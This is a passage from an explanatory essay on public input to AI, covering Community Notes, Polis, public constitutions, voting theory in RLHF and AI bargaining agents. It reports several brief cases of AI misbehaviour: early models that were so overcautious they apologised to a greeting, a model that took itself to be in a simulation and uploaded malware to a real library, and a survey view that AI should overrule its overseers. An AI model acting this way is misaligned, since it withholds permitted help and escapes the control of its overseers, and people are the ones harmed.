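The shortfall is worst for the corrections that matter most politically. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, blame the consensus rule. Even a correct note will get ratings like note A's if it rebuts a false claim that one camp wants to believe. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a rumour in June 2026 that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes against it, and X displayed none of them.

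A single line may also be too simple to describe disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second division, but only 11.7% of those that were most one-sided on it. A note could therefore win support from left-wing and right-wing people who trust health agencies and still go unpublished because people who distrust those agencies reject it. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. Selvam and colleagues warn that, with a second line, the algorithm might reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or tone.

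Community Notes is also vulnerable to coordinated raters. Selvam and colleagues found in simulations that organised groups could push some lower-quality notes over the threshold, and X has since added a safeguard. Groups can also try to bury good notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a correction as unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day. The timing does not prove that the appeal worked, but that channel and another made at least twenty other appeals between them.

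### AI writers and human raters

Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested the approach X adopted, in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. Anyone may apply to run an AI writer. X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

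Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, a single AI writer, run by X's own team and built on the company's Grok models, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful. They also found that the daily number of helpful notes from people and AI together rose by 86% in just over a year. AI probably caused much of this increase, since no person had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that received a helpful one.

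Outside evidence on the quality of AI-written notes is mixed. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 13.07% of the AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes, but raters rejected 1.12% of the AI notes and 4.13% of the human ones. The AI writer submitted its notes later and so received fewer ratings, which may have lowered its success rate.

Writing more notes does not make opposed camps easier to satisfy. DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumours and describes the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (Agents of Influence). To keep up its success rate, the bot began writing about health. Raters liked its notes on uncontroversial topics such as the causes of body odour, but reacted badly to notes on the safety of COVID vaccines. When writers must maintain a success rate that depends on approval from opposed camps, all of them,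 human or AI, have a reason to avoid the most divisive claims.

The company that owns the platform now also writes most of the corrections that readers see. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* raises concerns about Grok's role because Elon Musk, who controls X, has said he worked to make Grok "less woke". Human raters can reject slanted notes, but they offer less protection against omissions because they can only approve notes that somebody has proposed. For now, other writers can fill such gaps. In June, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI-proposed note.

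### Polis and Taiwan's Uber dispute

Polis asks people to submit short statements about an issue and to agree or disagree with each other's. The software then groups people who vote similarly. As on X, the groups are based on behaviour, not party labels. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that Polis looks for "group informed consensus", meaning statements that people both inside and outside any given group are likely to approve.

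A simple way to reward agreement across groups is to multiply their approval rates. Suppose Polis finds one group of 800 people and another of 200. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one approve of a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement that 70% of each group approves of has less support overall but scores 0.49. Both groups count equally, so the larger one cannot win by size alone. But a bland statement that settles no disagreement, such as "passengers should be safe", would score even higher.

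Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to deal with a dispute over Uber. The ministries of transport, economic affairs and finance brought the issue to vTaiwan, a public consultation process that civic technologists had helped create. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), participants first split into two opposing camps, but several points of agreement emerged as more people took part. Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister, took these points into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government then introduced new regulations. vTaiwan has since used Polis on dozens of issues, with more than 200,000 participants in all.

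Polis did only part of this work. *Conversation Networks* (2025) describes the facilitated meetings before and after the online vote as just as important as the vote itself. The earlier meetings produce better statements to vote on, and the later ones turn points of agreement into practical recommendations. In the Uber case, the consultation gave the parties a list of points that the two camps already agreed on. The parties then bargained in Tang's talks, where they could discuss terms and say what they would not accept.

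vTaiwan has also tried other methods. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a workshop on AI regulation on 20 December 2024, in which participants voted on statements, discussed them and voted again. The average opinion on one statement moved from slightly negative (−0.17) to clearly positive (0.69), though the effect varied a good deal between statements. ChatGPT summarised what each group of participants thought, so a commercial model influenced how the groups saw one another. The workshop is evidence that discussion can change minds. The Uber case remains the better example of a consultation that led to new rules.

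### Open code as a check on the owner

X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that outsiders can use them to reproduce the algorithm's decisions. Andreou and Sirivianos came close to doing so with a simplified version of the model. Given one note that X had published and one that raters had rejected, their version would score the published note higher 99.3% of the time.

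Suppose X secretly raised the threshold from 0.40 to 0.55. Note B, which scored 0.50, would disappear. Researchers who ran the public code would soon notice that notes scoring between 0.40 and 0.55 were missing and could tell the press, but they could not restore the notes. If X announced the change instead, users would still have no vote on it. X explains on its code repository that engineers develop the algorithm internally and export the code when they deploy an update. It invites outsiders to suggest alternative scoring methods, but only outside the core algorithm.

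Some decisions that affect whether a note is published are also outside the scoring formula. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to be published, and X sends contributors notifications asking them to rate particular notes. If X stopped sending them for notes on a certain topic, many of those notes would remain at "needs more ratings" even though the published code worked as described. Outsiders could see that the notes had few ratings but would struggle to find out why.

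Defenders can fairly reply that a closed system would be worse. When a platform's staff decide in private what to label, outsiders cannot find the errors. Public criticism of Community Notes has led to changes. Selvam and colleagues used the public data to find a weakness, and X deployed a remedy before they published. According to a comment submitted to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), complaints about slow notes prompted X to test a new scoring method in November 2025. In both cases, though, X had its own reasons to want a better system. Public criticism does much less to restrain an owner who wants the change that critics object to, unless users leave or a court or regulator can act on the evidence.

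Contributors have some leverage because the system cannot work without their ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos find that a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, so X would notice if even a modest number of these people stopped. Writers have less leverage than they did before September 2025, since AI could replace many of their notes. If X also let AI systems rate notes, it would no longer need the volunteers, and their objections to rule changes would matter much less.

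With Polis, the greater risk is that a government ignores the result. Taiwan's ministries had a reason to use the results of the Uber consultation because they had asked for it and had a dispute to resolve. A government that only wanted to appear consultative could publish the points of agreement and do nothing about them. But published votes at least make it harder for a minister to claim that the public is hopelessly divided. Participants also write many of the statements, which gives them more influence over the agenda than people had in the Habermas Machine experiments. A government could give the results more force by promising in advance to adopt, or publicly answer, every statement that reaches an agreed score, though it would still choose which issues to open for consultation.

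## Letting the public write the rules for AI models

A public consultation has more influence if its results are used directly to train an AI model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first language model trained on rules gathered from the public.

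Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a list of principles known as a constitution. Anthropic's employees had written the list, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. During training, a grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the new model learns from those choices which answers to give. Replacing the employees' list with the public's was a simple way to test what difference it made who wrote the principles.

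### From public statements to a constitution

The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance the sample by race using the survey company's data. They excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had submitted off-topic statements in pilot tests.

The researchers began with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything it judged irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. It rejected a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, for instance, because the model could not report anything.

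Polis sorted the voters into two groups, with roughly two-thirds in one and a third in the other. Each statement's score was the two groups' approval rates multiplied together. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement equally popular in both groups needed 85% approval in each to reach the cutoff.

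Two opposing statements failed this test, according to Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Excluding both prevented either group from imposing its view, but it gave the model no guidance on which should come first. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve any conflicts between the principles that passed.

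*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Requiring support from two groups is stricter than requiring a simple majority, but it gives little protection to a minority that doesn't form its own group. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 people reject a principle, all of them in the smaller group of 350. If everyone else approves, the principle scores 0.86 and passes easily.

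Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". After the merging, an idea that dozens of people had proposed counted no more than an idea from one person. Anthropic was unsure whether merging was the right decision, since keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

### How the public's rules changed the model

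The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it mostly described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
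| Mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 | 22 |

The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference. Either way, the 22-point gap is small, since it means raters would prefer the company's version about 53% of the time.

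When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. But on survey questions about politics, the public's model gave answers two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. If people want a model to be impartial, following their wishes can make its answers less representative of their views.

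None of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts.

Some technical decisions mattered more than the team expected. Early versions of both models were so overcautious that one answered "hey" by apologizing for its previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. The public had no vote on that weight, although it strongly affected how the models behaved.

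Anthropic later added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it did not replace its own rules with the public's. Anthropic employees led the writing of the current version, published in January 2026, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists several Claude models as contributors. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Expert reviewers may find problems that the public would miss, but these reviewers were neither elected nor drawn by lot.

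### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, but did not write rules.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Model Spec matched public opinion, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain the agreement.

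OpenAI's researchers and an AI system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted new wording on political content but declined to allow tailored political content or erotica. OpenAI pointed out that participants had judged each answer in isolation, without considering risks such as mass political persuasion or harm to children. This objection is fair, because someone who ranks one campaign message cannot see the effect of sending millions.

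But OpenAI soon changed its mind about erotica. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to allow it for adults by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By March 2026 OpenAI had backed away from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes this to problems in testing and a new focus on business customers. The survey may have influenced the original plan, but OpenAI seems to have backed away from it for commercial and technical reasons.

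In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released the participants' reasons as a dataset. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, collected about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, then made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted relevant Islamic context, but the shorter version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. Other researchers can study the disagreements in the full dataset, but releasing it did not commit OpenAI to changing any rule.

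In November 2025, six other companies, including Meta and Microsoft, held a forum with 503 people in India and the United States on how people should use AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, describes the forum's purpose as gathering "considered feedback", which leaves each company free to decide what to do with it.

### How ordinary training settles disagreements

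Hitzig and colleagues combined people's rankings into one order by averaging the position each answer received. This is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns more points the higher each voter ranks it.

Developers often use something similar without choosing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The reward model usually pools all the raters' judgments and gives each answer a single score, even if some people love it and others hate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this pooling implicitly combines the raters' preferences by Borda count.

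Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. The chatbot could recommend a choice, list pros and cons, or refuse to advise. Sixty raters prefer a recommendation, then the list, then a refusal. Forty prefer the list, then a refusal, then a recommendation. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against recommendation | Wins against list | Wins against refusal | Average |
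|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| List of pros and cons | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The list wins the Borda count, although 60% of raters prefer the recommendation to it. This may well be a good result, since nobody ranks the list last. But if the developer left refusals out of the possible answers, the recommendation would win by 60 to 40. Whoever generates the answers can therefore change the outcome without changing any rater's preferences.

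Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 who want a recommendation falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to the list, the list's average would fall to 59.5% and the recommendation would win. *Distributional Preference Learning* warns of this incentive and proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The recommendation's wide range would then alert the developer to the disagreement but would not settle it.

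### What voting theory rules out

Choosing a different rule would not solve every problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
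- No single voter always gets their way.

Majority voting fails because it can go round in a circle. Suppose three people rank the same answers as follows:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Recommendation | List | Refusal |
| Bea | List | Refusal | Recommendation |
| Chloe | Refusal | Recommendation | List |

Two of the three people prefer the recommendation to the list, two prefer the list to the refusal, and two prefer the refusal to the recommendation. Whichever option wins, two people would have preferred another.

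In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem about honest voting. If a voting rule always picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The theorem also applies to the Schulze method in the Habermas Machine, even though Omar could not gain by exaggerating in the high street example.

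Majority rule can still work in some cases despite these results. With only two options, it satisfies Arrow's conditions and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preference. With more options, majority cycles cannot arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own position. How cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions might fit this pattern, but a choice between liberty, equality and tradition might not.

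People could also score the options from 0 to 10, which gives information that Arrow's rankings leave out, but they would then have a reason to exaggerate. Picking one voter's ballot at random would remove any reason to lie, but the result could be extreme. The theorems also do not establish how often manipulation will succeed, and manipulation is harder when voters know little about one another's preferences. The theorems do not justify letting a company decide alone, either. If everyone deferred to the company, this would satisfy Arrow's first two conditions, but only by making the company the dictator.

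### How far a trained model can fall short

A voting rule can also choose badly because it ignores how much people care. Suppose there are only two possible answers, which people value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Value of recommendation | Value of list |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 people | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.66 |

If everyone reliably picks their favourite, the recommendation wins by 60 to 40 but gives people only 55% of the best achievable average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. In this example the ratio is 1.8.

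The size of the loss depends on how reliably people choose the answer they value more. In the standard model, the chance that someone chooses answer x over answer y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of x − value of y)))

where a higher β means more reliable choices. If β is 10, the 60 people with a weak preference choose the recommendation only 73% of the time, so it wins just 44% of all comparisons and the list comes out ahead. If β is 50, they choose it 99% of the time and it wins. Inconsistent choices reveal that a preference is weak, so more reliable raters can, oddly, make the outcome worse.

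Gölz and colleagues find that the best possible guarantee is a distortion of about β/2 when β is large. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this by looking for a mixture of answers that no alternative would beat in a majority of comparisons. With Amir, Bea and Chloe, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time. RLHF has a worse guarantee. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far training may move the model from its starting point, as they usually do. The distortion can be unlimited if the compared answers are not independent random draws from the same source.

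These are worst cases, so they do not show how badly any existing chatbot serves people. Even the best guarantee is weak, since at a β of 50 a method could meet it while delivering only about a twenty-fifth of the achievable benefit. Information about how strongly people feel could help, but collecting it would again tempt them to exaggerate.

### Explicit rules, representative slates and several models

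Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should deliberately decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. A developer would have to say, for example, that it uses a Borda count and explain why. People could then object to the choice and researchers could test alternatives, though the explanation would not make the choice fair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of such research, also treats alignment partly as a search for fair principles for including people's different values.

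Fish and colleagues try to represent disagreement instead of reducing it to one answer. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), a language model reads people's opinions, predicts how much they would agree with new statements, and writes statements that particular sets of people would support. A voting rule then selects a small slate of statements that represents large enough groups. If 1,000 people choose five statements, any 200 who support the same statement are enough to deserve representation. A standard condition called justified representation requires at least one of them to approve of a statement on the slate.

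In the 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice*, the method produced five statements representing Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. In Anthropic's exercise, a similar set might have included both a statement prioritizing the common good and one prioritizing individual liberty. That would have represented public opinion more accurately, but someone would still have to decide what a model does when the two conflict.

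A model could also treat people differently. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, so in the job example it would describe all the reasonable views. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request, so it would let the user ask for a recommendation. A distributionally pluralistic model gives different answers in the same proportions as a population would, so it would recommend a choice 60% of the time.

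Letting users choose works well for career advice, because the user bears most of the consequences, but badly when the consequences fall on other people. A campaigner who wants help manipulating voters would choose a model that provides it, and the voters would have no say. Such cases need a common rule, so personalisation can reduce but not eliminate the disputes the public has to settle.

### Who can amend or ignore the public's rules

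Participants in these projects could not make the companies adopt their rules, and the companies can reverse any rules they do adopt. When OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, it said that it writes the document and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct its models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One of the values is strengthening people's ability to make their own choices, but OpenAI decides what that requires. OpenAI and Anthropic could also remove their existing rules against helping with power grabs.

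There are good reasons not to make the rules too hard to change. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early for that, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. Public approval also doesn't guarantee safety. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes surveys in which 28% of participants said an AI system should overrule existing rules or the people in charge if it calculated that doing so would lead to a better result. If that became a majority view, there would be a strong case for limits that an ordinary vote could not remove. But a company that can veto every public decision can also use that power to protect its own interests.

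Models may also ignore rules that the company wants them to follow. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic told an audience at Harvard that he could not promise Claude would always obey its constitution. The Harvard Gazette cites a case in which Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and uploaded malware to a real software library. A model could just as easily break a rule written by the public through such a mistake, so people would need access to test results as well as a vote on the text.

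Rose (2026), who used to work at Meta, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that many early attempts at public input were treated as "nice to have" and kept apart from decisions that mattered. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council with more leverage, made up of 100 randomly selected Americans. The council would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions, which would apply for two years. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Later councils could keep, amend or replace them.

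The council would choose from existing texts instead of writing its own. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit texts. Companies would probably find it much easier to produce a serious one, and experts from government and industry would prepare the council's training materials. These advantages could narrow the debate before the council met. A separate budget for independent advisers and public drafts would help prevent this.

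Frazier's plan would still give the public more leverage than Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises did, because a company that ignored the council would lose money. But that leverage would depend on the government, which would be both the customer and the enforcer. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials may want to remove a model's restrictions. Unless Congress wrote the council's role into law, a president could stop requiring its constitutions as soon as one became inconvenient.

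## AI representatives that bargain for people

A public constitution sets one rule for everyone, but many conflicts involve only a few people, who may prefer to settle them on their own terms. Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes giving each person an AI representative for this purpose. Unlike the Habermas Machine, each representative argues or bargains for only one person or organisation. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

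### Coase's argument and what law must supply

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without any regulation. The polluter might continue to some extent, but would pay the neighbour enough to leave both better off. Coase meant this as a benchmark. In practice, transaction costs hinder such deals, because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and make sure the others keep their word. Cities therefore set general noise limits, even though some residents would accept a concert next door for €50.

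Krier thinks AI could remove most of these costs. A representative would learn its user's preferences from many conversations, for instance that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. It could also negotiate with a huge number of other representatives at once. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

The state would still have to decide who starts with which rights, since people cannot bargain over noise until they know whether the law protects the musician or the neighbor trying to sleep. Its courts would enforce agreements. It would also prohibit some acts outright, because nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. Krier would start from existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics.

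### A late concert, from claims to payment

Suppose a bar wants a band to play until 1 a.m. on a Friday, which would add €280 to its profit. Three people live upstairs, and local law lets any of them refuse music after 11 p.m. Jana has a newborn and would need €120 to accept the noise. Karim would need €60, and Lotte, who likes the band, would need €40.

The bar's representative sends its request to the residents' representatives, which estimate these minimums from what they know about their users. The residents need €220 in total, so a deal would create a gain of €60. If the two sides split the gain equally, the bar pays €250. Jana gets €130, Karim €70 and Lotte €50, each €10 more than their minimum. The money stays in escrow, an account neither side controls, until a sound meter confirms that the band stopped on time. If the two sides disagree about the reading, they can go to court. Without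 AI, the deal would collapse if negotiating it cost more than €60, the value of only an hour or two of everyone's time.

If the law instead protected the bar's right to play, the residents would have to offer at least €280 to stop the band, which is more than quiet is worth to them. The band plays under either rule, as Coase's argument implies, but under this one the residents lose their €250.

The starting right can also change whether the band plays. Suppose the concert added only €150 to the bar's profit. Residents with a right to quiet would refuse, because the bar could not pay the €220 they need. If the bar had the right to play, the residents would have to pay it €150 to stop the concert, and if they could afford only €100 between them, the band would play. Krier acknowledges this effect of wealth, as well as the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand far more for giving up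 a right than they would pay to acquire it. He therefore calls the allocation of starting rights a constitutional choice.

Residents may also exaggerate. If each receives what they ask for, Lotte can demand €90 and the bar will still accept, because the total is only €270. But if Karim also adds €50, the total rises to €320, the bar refuses, and nobody gets anything. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which software combines the residents' private minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, so exaggerating gains them nothing. However, satisfying Jana would require a common price of €120, or €360 in total, which would prevent a deal that could have benefited everyone.

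The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, no voluntary bargaining rule can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such impossibility results still apply when AI agents do the trading. Designers can only choose where the losses occur and whether people can see them.

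To discourage people from naming absurd prices, Krier proposes charging them a percentage of whatever they claim. At 10%, a false demand for €1,000 would cost €100. But Jana would also pay three times as much as Lotte for honestly reporting that the noise hurts her more.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Splitting the gain equally follows a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution picks the deal that maximises

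(x − a) × (y − b)

where x and y are what the two parties get from the deal, and a and b are their disagreement points. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. No other deal would be better for both parties, and parties in identical positions get the same. The result also doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each party's benefit, and removing an option that nobody would have chosen changes nothing.

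Suppose Eva and Max are dividing 100 between them:

| Situation | Eva gets | Max gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing without a deal | 50 | 50 |
| Eva has 40 without a deal, Max has nothing | 70 | 30 |
| Eva gets nothing without a deal, Max loses 20 | 60 | 40 |

When Eva already has 40, a deal adds only 60 to what they have between them. Each gets half of that 60, so Eva ends up with 70. The last row shows how a threat helps Eva. If she can make Max lose 20 by refusing, he will accept 40 instead of 50. A law against threats therefore affects the terms of deals that people appear to make freely.

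Poverty also weakens a bargaining position. Suppose Eva and Max both get nothing without a deal, but Max is poor and the first few euros matter most to him. If y euros are worth √y to him, the rule gives Eva about 67 euros and Max about 33, because Max would suffer more if the talks failed.

Nash's rule treats the two parties' gains alike but takes their starting positions as given. Even if Eva and Max had equally skilful representatives, Eva's advantage would carry over into the result.

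### Who would use and supply representatives

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, analyse AI agents that search, negotiate and trade for people. People will use an agent only if it makes better decisions than they would, or acceptable ones with much less effort. They will probably use agents first in markets where they already hire human agents or rely on large platforms, such as housing and job search. Someone who buys a home once a decade is at a disadvantage when dealing with professionals who sell homes every day, and an AI agent that draws on millions of past transactions could reduce that disadvantage.

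But sellers may benefit sooner than buyers. A home seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer also cares about schools, commuting time, layout and much else. Shahidi and colleagues point out that small errors in reporting so many preferences can add up. An agent must also be able to identify when it should ask its user before acting.

Making bargaining easier can also create problems. If every job seeker's agent applies for a thousand jobs, employers have to read far more applications, and applying is no longer much evidence that someone wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some sellers to make their prices harder to compare. Each person could gain from using an agent even if widespread use left everyone worse off, so they leave open whether agents would improve welfare overall.

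Much of the gain could go to whoever runs the marketplace. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, warns that a shopping assistant on a company's own website serves the company. He expects large platforms to keep a disproportionate share of the benefits if they can prevent outside agents from communicating freely across their services. Some platforms already try to keep these agents out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, where the court appears to be moving towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform. If that becomes the rule, a platform could veto its customers' choice of representative. The paper proposes instead that anyone entitled to use a service may normally send an authorised agent to use it for them.

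### Anthropic's market for 69 employees

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI representatives traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, who each had $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their representative should behave. The representatives then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees again.

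Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every employee's representative was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees learned which version was real, and how the versions differed, only after they had answered a survey. The real version used only Opus. Its representatives made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

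| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an offered item sold | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

The average price was about $20, so the price differences were roughly 12 to 13%. One seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus also found better opportunities to trade.

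The employees did not seem to notice any disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

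The survey respondents had seen the results of all four markets before answering, so they could compare more outcomes than an ordinary customer could. But the sample is small, and people selling things they no longer want may not care about two dollars. The survey is good evidence that people can overlook a modest loss on cheap goods, and weaker evidence about how they would react to a worse salary or rent.

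Asking a representative to bargain aggressively didn't help. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that this finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions did affect results. Skill in using AI may therefore still matter.

Many participants enjoyed the experiment, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One representative bought its user a snowboard that matched his taste but was identical to the one he already owned. The participants were volunteers trading with their colleagues, whereas companies would have much stronger reasons to exploit a weak representative.

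### Unequal models and watchful users

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar differences in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. As a baseline, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, negotiate with itself. When a weaker model replaced it on one side, that model paid 1 to 2% more as the buyer or received 7 to 14% less as the seller.

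A 2% loss on a €400,000 home is €8,000. These models are now old, and the gaps could be smaller or larger with today's models. Still, in both experiments the user with the weaker model got worse terms, so unequal access could steadily transfer money from people who use free models to companies that pay for the best ones.

Two weak models also accepted prices above the buyer's budget, in about 6% and 12% of cases. When the budget was large, agents often settled as soon as the price was within it. Some told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price.

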